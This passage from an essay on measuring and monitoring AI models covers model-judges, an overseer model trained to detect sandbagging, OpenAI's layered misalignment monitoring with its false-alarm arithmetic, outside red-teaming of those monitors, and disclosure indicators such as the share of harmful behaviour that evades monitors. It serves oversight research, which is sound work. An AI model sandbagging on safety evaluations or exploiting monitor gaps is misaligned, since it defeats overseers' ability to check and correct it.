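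Similarity between the judge and the model it measures may also help. Huang and colleagues suggested that a Claude model might understand what another Claude was trying to do better than an outsider would. This is plausible for habitual phrases or a particular way of declining requests. However, some of a related model's apparent insight may come from having more context, as in self-assessment, and that context would also help an outside model. To separate the effects of similarity and context, researchers would have to give a related and an unrelated judge of similar ability the same full conversations and score both against human labels. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether models faithfully audit other models from the same company.

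In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes the compromise of training a separate model, the overseer, to become an expert on the measured one. The research organisation Transluce would run many experiments, written as short programs, on the measured model and train the overseer to predict their results. To find sandbagging, for example, a program could generate 20 tasks, give them to the model with and without a "safety eval" label, and check whether the label lowers the quality of its work by more than 1.5 points out of 10. For honesty, a program could vary whether the car seller has a legal duty to disclose the fault.

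Steinhardt argues that such training data can never be wrong, because running the program shows the result. But the result may not measure what it is meant to. In the sandbagging example, a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, rates the quality of the work. If that judge underrated hedged answers, the overseer would learn to predict the judge's mistakes along with the measured model's behaviour. So the plan still depends on small measuring models whose error rates somebody has to check.

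### OpenAI's layers

Developers can combine methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its models internally. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and then a human response. The order suggests that the probes, which need little compute, cover most of the traffic, and that the more resource-intensive layers investigate what the probes find.

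Combining layers in this way can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts contain misconduct, and a probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It passes on 950 real cases and 49,950 false alarms. If a reviewer then keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, 855 real cases and 999 false alarms remain. Nearly half the remaining flags are correct, compared with one in 52 for the single monitor in the earlier example.

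That calculation assumes the two layers make unrelated mistakes. If the reviewer tends to misjudge the same transcripts as the probe, the reviewer might keep 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, and only about one flag in 13 would be correct. The similarity that Goel and colleagues measured therefore matters within a monitoring system too. A probe and a text reviewer use different evidence, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of two text reviewers, but confirming this would require testing the reviewer on the probe's false alarms.

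Layers are less useful for counting how often a model expresses a value, because the reviewer never sees the cases that the probe misses. In the example, the system misses 145 of the 1,000 cases. To estimate the frequency, a developer would also have to send a random sample of unflagged replies through the later layers.

OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and deliberately tries to break the system. Recorded incidents are probably the easiest test, because somebody has already noticed them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test in which METR and Redwood Research staff found a number of gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI treats monitoring as only part of the evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside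 fixed tests and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

### What developers could report

In 2025, outsiders had very little information about the monitors that the main AI companies used in-house. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* was written without access to these monitors or knowledge of any public evaluations of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some details, but each chose what to report.

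Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly disclose five indicators of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. They chose the five from 21 candidates for being both informative and feasible to report. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Each indicator had been reported by at least one of the companies, but no company had reported all five. The table lists the indicators, with a possible equivalent of each for value labels.

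| Indicator | For monitoring reasoning | Equivalent for value labels |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant facts about the model's design | Qualified outsiders can label a random sample of each model's replies |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning | How far people agree on which values the replies express |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning matches what the model actually computed | Whether the values a model states match those in its advice |
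| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitors | True and false positive rates for each value and each measured model |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone | How much better the measuring model does with the full conversation, or with activations, than with the reply alone |

Detection would be the most useful of these for measuring values, but auditors should insist on seeing both the false negative rate and the false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything misses nothing, so a low miss rate alone can't show that a monitor works. Auditors should also ask how many human labels each rate is based on.

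Davies and Bearman don't prescribe how developers should measure each indicator. This leaves room for better methods and makes the indicators harder to game, but it also makes developers harder to compare, and the lack of standard tests already makes that difficult. For value labels, a shared set of a few hundred human-labelled replies would help, as long as developers kept it out of their training data and added replies from each new model.

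Disclosure may not change much by itself. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra drew considerable scrutiny, and the company released the model anyway. Most of the published figures also come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat their audit with deeper access.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a first version of this arrangement. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The rules cover conflicts of interest, which matter here because Goodfire builds probes and may have to assess a system that relies on them. Assessors with such access could have people label a random sample of private conversations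 from each model, then publish the measuring model's error rates without releasing the conversations.
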